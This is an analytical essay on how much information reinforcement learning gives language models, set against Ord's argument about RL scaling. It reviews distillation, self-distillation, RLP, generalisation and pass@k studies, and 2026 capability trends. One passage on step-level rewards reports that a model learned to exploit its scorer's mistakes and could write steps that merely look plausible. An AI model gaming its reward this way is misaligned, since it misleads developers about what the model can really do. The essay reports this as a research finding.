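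Thinking Machines Lab cites these results from the developers of the Qwen3 models, who compared the method with RL from a similar starting point:

| Further training | Processor-hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| RL | 17,920 | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4% | 63.3% |

In its own test, the company raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. Extrapolating from a smaller imitation run, it estimated that reaching 70% by imitating more teacher-written solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the compute used to write the solutions.

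None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a base model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result to teach the original base model. The student caught up with the teacher in under ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute than the RL had. But a developer starting without a teacher would have to do both, which takes 1–2% more compute than RL alone. The saving comes from reusing the teacher for other models. The company concludes that most of the compute in RL goes to searching for a good strategy, which another model can learn with much less compute once it has been found.

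DeepSeek's results with ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates finished solutions, support the same conclusion. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, while the same base model scored 72.6% after imitating solutions from R1. *DeepSeek-R1* nevertheless concludes that exceeding existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. A frontier developer can use distillation to make smaller models or to combine several specialists, but it has no stronger teacher for its best model.

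### Error messages in place of a teacher

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. The model first writes a program, and the test system returns a message, such as a division-by-zero error with its line number. With that message added to the prompt, the same model recalculates the probability of every token in its program. Each token then gains or loses credit depending on whether it became more or less likely.

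The message can contain far more than one bit. A message of 30 tokens, each as surprising as ordinary text, supplies about 90 bits, though many may be useless. The method needs no second attempt, so it adds little compute to each step.

On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO still beat GRPO when every token in an attempt received the same average score, so the gain came partly from the extra information and partly from scoring each token separately.

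In SDPO, the model reread a failed attempt along with its error messages and, if another attempt at the problem in the same group had succeeded, that successful solution. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with only error messages, 42.6% with only successful solutions and 48.3% with both.

SDPO can use successful solutions even when the environment returns only pass or fail. In five-hour runs on science questions and tool use, it beat the better version of GRPO in seven of ten comparisons. Its answers were also less than a third as long on average, so both training episodes and later use take less compute.

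The method requires a model that can identify its own mistakes. The method's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training also became unstable unless the self-teacher changed slowly. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) found that self-distillation on maths used nearly eight times fewer tokens than GRPO but also required a moderately capable model.

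*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a design that takes more compute. The model receives a critique, writes a second answer, and then learns to give that better answer the first time. Cursor used a form of text feedback to train a commercial model, Composer 2.5, because a single reward is hard to assign to the right decisions in an episode of hundreds of thousands of tokens. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives the example of feedback after an incorrect tool call.

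### Rewards for predicting ordinary text

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, moved RL into the last phase of pretraining. Before predicting the next token of a document, the model writes a chain of thought. Its reward is

log(probability of the correct token with the thought) − log(probability without it)

A slowly updated copy of the model provides the second probability. If a thought raises the probability from one in eight to one in two, the reward is 2 bits. This requires no checker, and in principle every token of ordinary text can provide a reward.

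In practice this takes a lot of compute. The standard settings used 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so the model could generate over 32,000 tokens to learn from one token of text. Although the method can give a reward at every token of a document, it gives few rewards for the amount of text the model generates. In the experiments, Hatamizadeh and colleagues gave rewards at only one random token per document.

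RLP still used compute efficiently. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 170 million tokens with RLP took as much compute as ordinary pretraining on 6 billion, and its average score was 43.4%, compared with 38.0% for ordinary pretraining. A 12-billion-parameter model trained with RLP at first scored 18.5 points higher than the ordinary version, but only 2.8 points higher after both had the same fine-tuning and RL, so later training could also provide much of the early gain.

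In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a related method more efficient by using RL only on selected tokens that were hard to predict and ordinary pretraining on the rest. They also shortened the model's chains of thought as training went on.

### Why simple rewards have held up

DeepSeek tried step-level rewards for R1 and abandoned them. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, and DeepSeek found no way to judge steps both accurately and in large numbers. The model also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, so the scorer would have needed repeated retraining. The scorer helped choose among finished answers, but its benefit during large-scale RL didn't justify the compute. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that this failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

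Later work describes the same risks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may learn to write steps that merely look plausible. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), step-level feedback can also lead to needlessly long reasoning, which would use up some of the compute the feedback saves. Outcome rewards carry little information, but *VeriGate* (2026) points out that they are hard to exploit when the checker is reliable. R1 and ScaleRL made large gains by comparing whole attempts within a group, without scoring individual steps.

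More compute also favours simple outcome rewards in one respect. These rewards are noisy but right on average, and more attempts average out the noise. More attempts don't remove a learned scorer's systematic errors, so such a scorer could speed up learning in a short run but limit the final performance of a long one.

The better choice may depend on the model. Hübotter and colleagues note that SDPO's token scores, unlike GRPO's, are biased in this sense. Mixing the two methods helped a weak model that was poor at judging its own mistakes, but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one.

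### Which methods could make the curve steeper

A method makes the RL curve steeper only if its advantage grows during training. In Ord's square-root argument, the slope halves because episodes get longer while each still supplies one bit. If the useful information per episode instead grows in proportion to episode length, the total grows in proportion to compute, and the slope doesn't halve.

| Method | Probable effect | Reason |
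|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Shift | Ten times more possible scores add only 3.3 bits |
| Stopping hopeless attempts | Shift | Saves a roughly constant share of tokens |
| Tasks near a 50% pass rate | Steeper late in a run | Information no longer dwindles as the model masters its problems |
| Step scores | Steeper if episodes lengthen and the scores stay accurate | Longer episodes have more steps to score |
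| On-policy distillation | Steeper up to about the teacher's level | Every token receives a score, but the teacher limits what the student can learn |
| Text feedback | Unknown | One final message may not grow with the episode, but feedback after each action would |
| RLP | Unknown | The comparisons don't trace gains over a wide range of compute |

These predictions depend on more information leading to higher scores, and the experiments are too small to test them. The science and tool-use runs by Hübotter and colleagues took about 20 processor-hours each, while the longest ScaleRL run took 5,000 times as many. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts, which could come from a shift in the curve, a steeper slope or both.

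## Whether fewer bits mean less capability

DeepSeek's R1-Zero became five times as accurate on AIME using less than a megabyte of scores, which is less than one five-millionth of the information that Ord's figures imply for a large pretraining run. This could not have happened if capability depended only on the number of bits. Either a bit from RL is worth much more than a bit from pretraining, or AIME doesn't measure the abilities a model lacks when it receives so few bits, and there is evidence for both explanations.

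### Bits about the task

RL often improves a strong base model within tens of steps. With DeepSeek's settings, ten steps supply at most 5,120 bits (640 bytes), about as much as a paragraph of plain text. Ten steps of pretraining supply far more bits but barely change a model.

One explanation is that the two kinds of training supply information about different things. Pretraining trains the model to predict every token, including street names, turns of phrase and the choice between "so" and "therefore". Very little of this information affects whether the model can finish a proof. In RL, the reward for an attempt depends only on whether the model did the task.

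If one in 10,000 of pretraining's bits helped with competition maths, Ord's ratio of 30,000 for a 10,000-token episode would fall to 3. Nobody has measured this fraction, and it surely varies between skills, but without it Ord's ratio of bits can't be converted into a ratio of capability.

Pretraining's other bits may even interfere with learning a task, because the small part of each update that helps with the task competes with the rest of the update. Similarly, when developers reduce the size of the updates towards the end of a pretraining run, the model improves quickly, although each token supplies no more information than before. How much a model learns therefore depends on the noise in its updates as well as on the number of bits.

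A second piece of evidence that fewer bits need not mean less capability is less convincing. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well than a policy gradient, even though imitation gives the model a target for every token. But the model has to find the successful attempts itself, so imitation provides no more bits than a policy gradient does.

The explanation works only when the model needs a small change. Choosing among 1,000 methods that the model already knows takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits. Learning a language and the facts people write about in it takes far more bits than RL could supply with any realistic amount of compute. Earlier game-playing agents, which started with no knowledge, needed huge amounts of practice to master even simple Atari games.

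Developers now often add a stage called mid-training before RL, in which the model predicts text that resembles the RL tasks. This raises the pass rate enough for RL to start and leaves less for RL to change. Part of the gain shown on a chart of RL compute therefore depends on earlier training that the chart leaves out.

### A method the model knew but rarely used

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, constructed a case in which a model learns from a few verdicts what it does not learn from millions of training examples. Their models had to find the parity of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, which is the product of all 50. In the training data, 25% of the examples showed each intermediate result of multiplying the numbers one at a time, and the other 75% gave only the answer.

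After next-token training on about ten million examples, a model that always chose its most likely token answered immediately and was right half the time, no better than chance. RL then raised its accuracy to 100% almost at once, with as few as 64 attempts per step.

The model had learned the step-by-step method during pretraining, but used it only as often as the examples did. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, it wrote out the steps 25% of the time and got the right answer. It guessed the other 75% of the time, and half of those guesses were right. So 62.5% of its answers were correct, and 40% of the correct answers came from the step-by-step method.

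If each round of training kept only the correct answers, the share of long answers would rise from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Tsilivis and colleagues show that the long method becomes the model's default once its share passes one third, so one round is enough in this idealised version.

The result depends heavily on what pretraining provides. When 75% of the examples showed the steps, next-token training quickly solved the task by itself. When RL started too early in pretraining, it sometimes failed even though the answers grew longer. A developer who could force the model to write out the steps would not have needed RL. Still, Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Llama models on mixtures of short and long solutions to ordinary maths problems, so the pattern isn't limited to parity.

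### Twenty-six bytes of training

RL can also work when the model has almost nowhere to store what it learns. The experiments in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* froze all 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 new numbers. Each of the model's weight matrices, W, changed according to

W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, S and V come from a standard decomposition of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which the matrices share. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

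The team trained the model on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school maths problems, making three passes with four attempts at each problem per pass. Those 90,000 attempts could supply up to 90,000 bits, over 400 times what the 13 numbers could hold. So even RL's small supply of information was far more than the model had to store for this task.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised training |
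|---|---|---|
| None (stated baseline) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training worked best with at least a million trained parameters. The paper's explanation resembles the argument about targeted bits. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store the wording along with the method. In RL, features that lead to success recur among the rewarded attempts, while accidental features average out.

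However, the size of the gain is doubtful. The paper's second results table lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation. After RL on 13 parameters with a harder set of problems, the score was 91.8%. From that baseline, RL adds less than four points, and the supervised model's 83% would be lower than the untrained model's score. The table also contains a baseline of 76.0%, but for a model with 3 billion parameters. Different prompts or rules for reading the answer could explain the gap between the untrained model's two scores, in which case much of the 15-point gain may come from learning to present answers properly.

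The harder benchmarks in the same table give somewhat better support. Training 13 parameters raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the parameters. Training 196 parameters gave 87% of the full gain. These baselines also come from the other team, so a difference in test conditions could inflate the gains.

Qwen models may also be unusually easy to improve in this way. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% on GSM8K with 13 trained parameters, while a Llama model reached only 85% with about 500 and hardly improved with fewer than five. The paper suggests that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, RL needed few bits because the model had already learned how to solve them, and the result may not extend to tasks that pretraining covers less well.

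*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise concludes that RL changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. A small change in the parameters can evidently produce a large change in behaviour, but this doesn't settle whether it can also produce skills that pretraining didn't prepare the model to learn.

### Ord's guess about breadth

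Ord had already asked how RL could succeed with so little information. His best guess was that the shortage limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. RL can take a model to a very high level in the fields it practises, but should improve it less in the many others.

Ord's precedent is game-playing AI. DeepMind's Atari agents far surpassed people at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program could beat any human player but could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, from particle physics to fan fiction. Users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept discovering abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about, and Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL grows.

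He also accepts part of the argument about targeted bits. He notes that learning whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for that task, while learning the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is. He and the people who find RL efficient therefore disagree mostly about which capabilities to count. For AIME, a few relevant bits may be as good as many irrelevant ones, but some of the bits that are irrelevant to AIME are relevant to other things a language model is asked to do.

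General progress through RL would take more compute if training in one field helped little in others. Suppose that training a model well in one field takes RL compute equal to 1% of pretraining. Covering 100 fields would then take as much compute as pretraining if nothing carried over between them, and much less if training in each field also improved several others.

### Maths practice tested in other fields

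Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley measured this in October 2026. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with RL on 48,000 maths problems, then tested them on 14 benchmarks outside maths. For comparison, they trained copies of both models to imitate 40,000 maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. A selection of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, RL | Qwen, imitation | Gemma before | Gemma, RL | Gemma, imitation |
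|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
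| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |

Maths RL improved Qwen on 8 of the 14 outside benchmarks and Gemma on only 4. These gains are broader than Ord's Atari example would suggest, but much less consistent than people expect from a larger pretraining run. In one tool-use problem, the original Qwen model correctly made a single request for facts about axolotls. After maths RL, it made the same request, then generated the rest of the exchange itself and repeated the request. The grader marked this response wrong.

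The imitation results suggest that a shortage of bits isn't what causes narrowness. Imitation supplied information with every token, yet Gemma got worse on all 14 outside benchmarks and Qwen on 10. A narrow choice of training material seems to matter more than how many bits it supplies. However, Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for imitation, which makes the comparison less reliable. The score of 0% on HaluEval also suggests that the models had stopped answering in the required form, since the benchmark asks for a yes or no and guessing would score far higher.

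To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues treat a model as first choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. RL makes the strategies that succeed in training more likely, and some of that preference carries over to other tasks. In a simplified limit, the model keeps only the favoured strategies and their relative frequencies:

chance of choosing a valid strategy = (original probability of strategies both favoured and valid) ÷ (original probability of all favoured strategies)

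Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and maths practice favours A and B so strongly that the model stops using C. On a new task where only A works, the chance of choosing a working strategy rises from 50% to 62.5%. On a task where B and C both work, it falls from 50% to 37.5%. Where only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore improve performance on one task and ruin it on another without teaching the model anything new.

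More varied practice problems seem to help. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its score on CodeContests, a programming benchmark, from 23.6% to 30.2%. It also raised the AIME 2024 score from 33.1% to 46.2%, so the coding practice apparently helped with maths. But scores for tool use and following instructions fell further.

None of this fully tests Ord's guess about how more RL compares with more pretraining. Cheng and colleagues didn't give either model more pretraining, and 200 steps of RL on models of this size provide little evidence about RL at a company that trains its models on hundreds of kinds of task.

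### Reliability or new abilities

If RL mostly changes which strategies a model prefers, it might never enable the model to solve a problem that the base model could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving each model many attempts at every problem. On maths, programming and visual reasoning, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

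RL can raise a model's single-attempt accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. In a hypothetical example, a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, for an average of 5.5%. With 256 attempts at each, it almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second. If RL raises the first success rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem however many times it tries.

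Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their own training run, where the pass rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved. Unlike RL, training a model to imitate a stronger one raised its success rate at every number of attempts.

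Other teams have found that longer RL training can widen the range of problems a model solves. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a project called ProRL reported that this range kept expanding on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, but plateaued on others. Prolonged training may eventually shift from reinforcing common solutions to reinforcing rare ones. This doesn't directly contradict Yue and colleagues, who left open whether a model given much more RL would overtake its base model.

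The results from Cheng and colleagues contain both patterns. For Qwen, before and after maths RL:

| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 4 attempts | RL, 1 attempt | Base, 1,024 attempts | RL, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 86.2% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 32.3% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 22.8% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
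| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

Pass@1024 fell in five of the six maths comparisons across the two models. The exception was Qwen on AIME 2025. But each of Qwen's AIME changes comes from two questions, and neither change is statistically significant. Of the two questions lost on AIME 2024, the base model had solved one in only three of 1,024 attempts and the other in only one.

Gemma's pass@1024 rose more on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets. It went from 16% to 30%, although the single-attempt score fell. This rise is also more interesting because the RL training used only maths. The original Gemma model failed one of these puzzles in all 1,024 attempts, but the RL-trained model solved it 749 times.

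RL can add an ability in practice. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense RL only makes existing outputs more likely. But if a correct solution turns up once in a billion attempts of 10,000 tokens, finding it takes ten trillion tokens, about as many as Ord estimates for GPT-4's pretraining. A base model with that success rate does not have the ability in any practical sense. On the Gemma puzzle, 1,024 failed attempts before RL imply a success rate below about 0.3%, and RL raised it to 73%.

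Cheng and colleagues also used another AI model to classify the method behind each answer. On average, 16 attempts at a question used 3.24 different methods before RL and 2.66 after it. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts. The base model probably uses some of those methods too, but rarely. A method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

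### Problems the model has not yet solved

Part of the disagreement may come from which problems RL trains on. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that the chance of solving a problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the pass rate. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance within 256 attempts is practically 100%. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable, but can't widen the range of problems it solves.

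The number of bits is a particularly poor guide to gains in pass@256, the chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts. An attempt supplies the most information when the pass rate is 50%, yet raising that rate to 51% has no measurable effect on pass@256. Raising a pass rate from 0.1% to 0.2% increases pass@256 from 23% to 40%, even though each attempt at the 0.1% rate supplies only about 0.01 bits.

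Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 7,500 maths problems for 20 passes. Over the last three-quarters of training, from the fifth pass to the twentieth, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed all 256 attempts on a larger number that the base model had solved.

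They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. GRPO normally gets no training signal from such a group, but here each failure received a fixed penalty, which made other approaches relatively more likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, or three more questions out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, pass@256 stayed at or slightly above its original level, and the refined version's single-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's.

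This is good evidence that ordinary RL loses some solutions while gaining others, which masks some of its gains. It is weaker evidence that RL can add many new solutions. Chen and colleagues tested one small model on one training set. They also found that accepting a correct answer anywhere in the response raised the base model's scores, so some apparent gains from short RL runs come from presenting answers better. This is another reason to be cautious about the 76% baseline in the 13-parameter study.

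Help from a stronger model can add more capability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near the limit of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. But the teacher supplies many of the bits, so these gains don't show what RL can do with verdicts alone.

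When a task has many steps, doing each step more reliably can amount to a new ability for anyone who needs the whole task done. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves small sub-tasks the model can already do, which lets it build longer solutions that it could not produce before. The chances of success at each step multiply, so raising each of ten steps from 50% to 90% raises success on the whole task from about 0.1% to 35%.

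Such gains may arrive late. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that under suitable training a model can suddenly begin to generalise after a long period of RL. Similarly, the chess models in the study by Shen and colleagues sometimes came to favour correct moves they had almost never chosen before. A run that stops early would miss these gains and could wrongly suggest that RL only sharpens abilities the model already has.

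### What greater reliability is worth

Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can save a lot of inference compute. On four of the five benchmarks in the table above, Qwen did about as well with one attempt after maths RL as the base model did with four. The RL run used 200 steps of 8,192 attempts, or about 1.6 million in total. A developer who replaces four attempts with one saves three per question, so after about 550,000 questions they have saved as many attempts as the training used. Breaking even takes more questions if the trained model writes longer answers, and the calculation leaves out the compute for updating the model.

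Four attempts are useful only if someone can tell which is right, and nobody can easily check four business plans or four long research reports. For such work, the single-attempt success rate matters most, and the base model's high pass@1024 is of very little use. RL is therefore much more valuable there than the comparison with four attempts suggests, provided the skill it trains carries over from tasks with a checker to tasks without one.

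If RL can only make a model reliable at what its base model could already do, the base model's score with many attempts is a ceiling, and returns must shrink as the RL-trained model approaches it. Yue and colleagues found that six RL algorithms all remained more than 40 percentage points below that ceiling, so even on their view there was plenty left to gain. Once RL reached the ceiling, progress would need a better base model, which is the worst case for Ord's developer whose pretraining has stalled. If longer training on harder problems instead keeps adding abilities, the developer can keep improving the model without a new base, although each ability may still take a lot of RL compute.

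## What the argument predicted for AI progress and what happened

In November 2025 Ord expected that developers might get another jump or two in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 by scaling RL a further 10 or 100 times, after which RL would be too expensive to scale much more. He argued that longer reasoning would then be the only form of compute scaling left, so further gains would multiply the cost of every answer. He concluded that AI would progress more slowly than people had thought and that advanced AI would take longer to arrive.

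Ord attached no dates or benchmark scores to this forecast, and "a jump or two" could describe almost any amount of progress. Readers can still check its direction. If the forecast was right, progress should have slowed as RL became expensive, and users should have had to pay more for each gain.

### What else has to stall

A shallow RL slope slows progress only if nothing else makes up for it. Ord assumed that pretraining had already stalled. His forecast also depends on better methods contributing little, and the slope doesn't measure how much they contribute.

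Suppose a benchmark score depends on the amount of RL compute, C, multiplied by an efficiency factor, A, which rises as methods improve:

score = constant + s × log₁₀(A × C)

Here are four invented years of progress:

| Slope, s | Growth in RL compute | Growth in efficiency | Points gained in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4× | none | 9 |
| 15 | 4× | 10× | 24 |
| 15 | none | 40× | 24 |
| 30 | 4× | 1.6× | 24 |

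A 24-point rise in scores doesn't by itself show whether the slope was 15 or 30. Fast progress therefore doesn't refute Ord's slope, which describes how much scores rise with more compute when methods stay the same. Refuting it would require a frontier developer to publish scores from one recipe over a wide range of RL compute. The curves that Meta and Microsoft AI published in 2026 don't provide this, because Meta counted steps instead of compute and Microsoft AI changed its settings along the way.

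The same reasoning limits what Ord could infer from his charts. With a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a year in which compute grows fourfold can bring a gain of 9 points or 24, depending on a factor the charts don't measure.

### Faster gains in 2026

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would take. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calculated how quickly this horizon had been doubling. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues gave a new figure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

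| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5× |
| METR's November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10× |

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR changed its tasks in between, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

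Greenblatt's essay offers some evidence for Ord's view. Greenblatt had thought it reasonably plausible that a great increase in RL would produce eight-hour horizons by August 2025. It didn't, and he saw no very large jumps that year despite large increases in RL. If progress had continued at its mid-2025 pace, Ord's forecast would look much better than it does now.

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, shows a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of November 2025, scored about 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter. The best score had previously been rising by about 14 points a year.

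Most forecasters had expected less progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). That was higher than most forecasts, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

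The FrontierMath scores allow a rough check on how much of this progress could have come from more RL compute. Going from 40% to 94% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 23. On o1's charts, a tenfold increase in RL compute doubled the odds on AIME, and a tenfold increase in inference compute quadrupled them. At those rates, achieving the FrontierMath gain in nine months would take about 36,000 times as much RL compute, or 190 times as much inference compute.

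FrontierMath is a different benchmark, and the odds of solving its problems may respond differently to compute. But no developer can have increased its RL compute by close to 36,000 times in that period. Either RL had become much more productive than in 2024, or most of the improvement came from something else.

### Pretraining after GPT-5.2

One candidate is pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its private codebase. The losses are log-perplexities, which Raschka (2026) defines in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token.

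In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Small differences in loss compound over a passage because they apply to every token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct token a probability of 40% (as a geometric average), and 0.76 means 47%. Over 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss gives the correct passage about three million times as much probability.

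The data support Ord's premise for the time he was writing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years therefore came from post-training and longer reasoning. But pretraining improved again with GPT-5.3, a few months after Ord's paper.

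Ord suspects the shape of the chart is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it's possible, since OpenAI admits its sample of private code is small. OpenAI also switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o. The new tokens cover slightly more text on average, so they are harder to predict, which would hide some improvement if OpenAI didn't correct for it. The fall in 2026 could also partly reflect a larger share of code in the training text.

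However, an artefact would give Ord's forecast little support. If the flat stretch is the error, pretraining never stalled. If the recent fall is the error instead, pretraining contributed less to the gains of 2026, and RL, inference and better methods must have contributed more.

OpenAI plotted the losses by date, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of a fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better data and algorithms. Even a real fall therefore doesn't prove that adding compute has become productive again. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

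Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains from better data and better model recipes separately, on a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Six years of better data improved the models as much as using 12 times more compute, and six years of better recipes improved them as much as using 3.7 times more. If the two gains multiply, pretraining became about 44 times more efficient over the six years, or nearly twice as efficient each year. They trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested the models on fairly easy questions, so the figures for frontier models could be quite different.

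### Less compute than outsiders assumed

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 also suggest that better methods contributed to recent progress. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes RL. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" of the models.

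This doesn't contradict Ord's claim about RL, though it is awkward for anyone who expected progress to follow compute. Suppose o3's RL took 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of Ord's figure for pretraining, and GPT-5's took 10²⁵, the tenfold increase he inferred. A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total would then have used less than ten times as much RL compute as GPT-5, which is within the range where Ord still expected gains. Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore aren't evidence of what happens when a developer scales RL far beyond that range.

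They do show that a developer could advance the frontier without training at that scale. McCandlish expects this to continue. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

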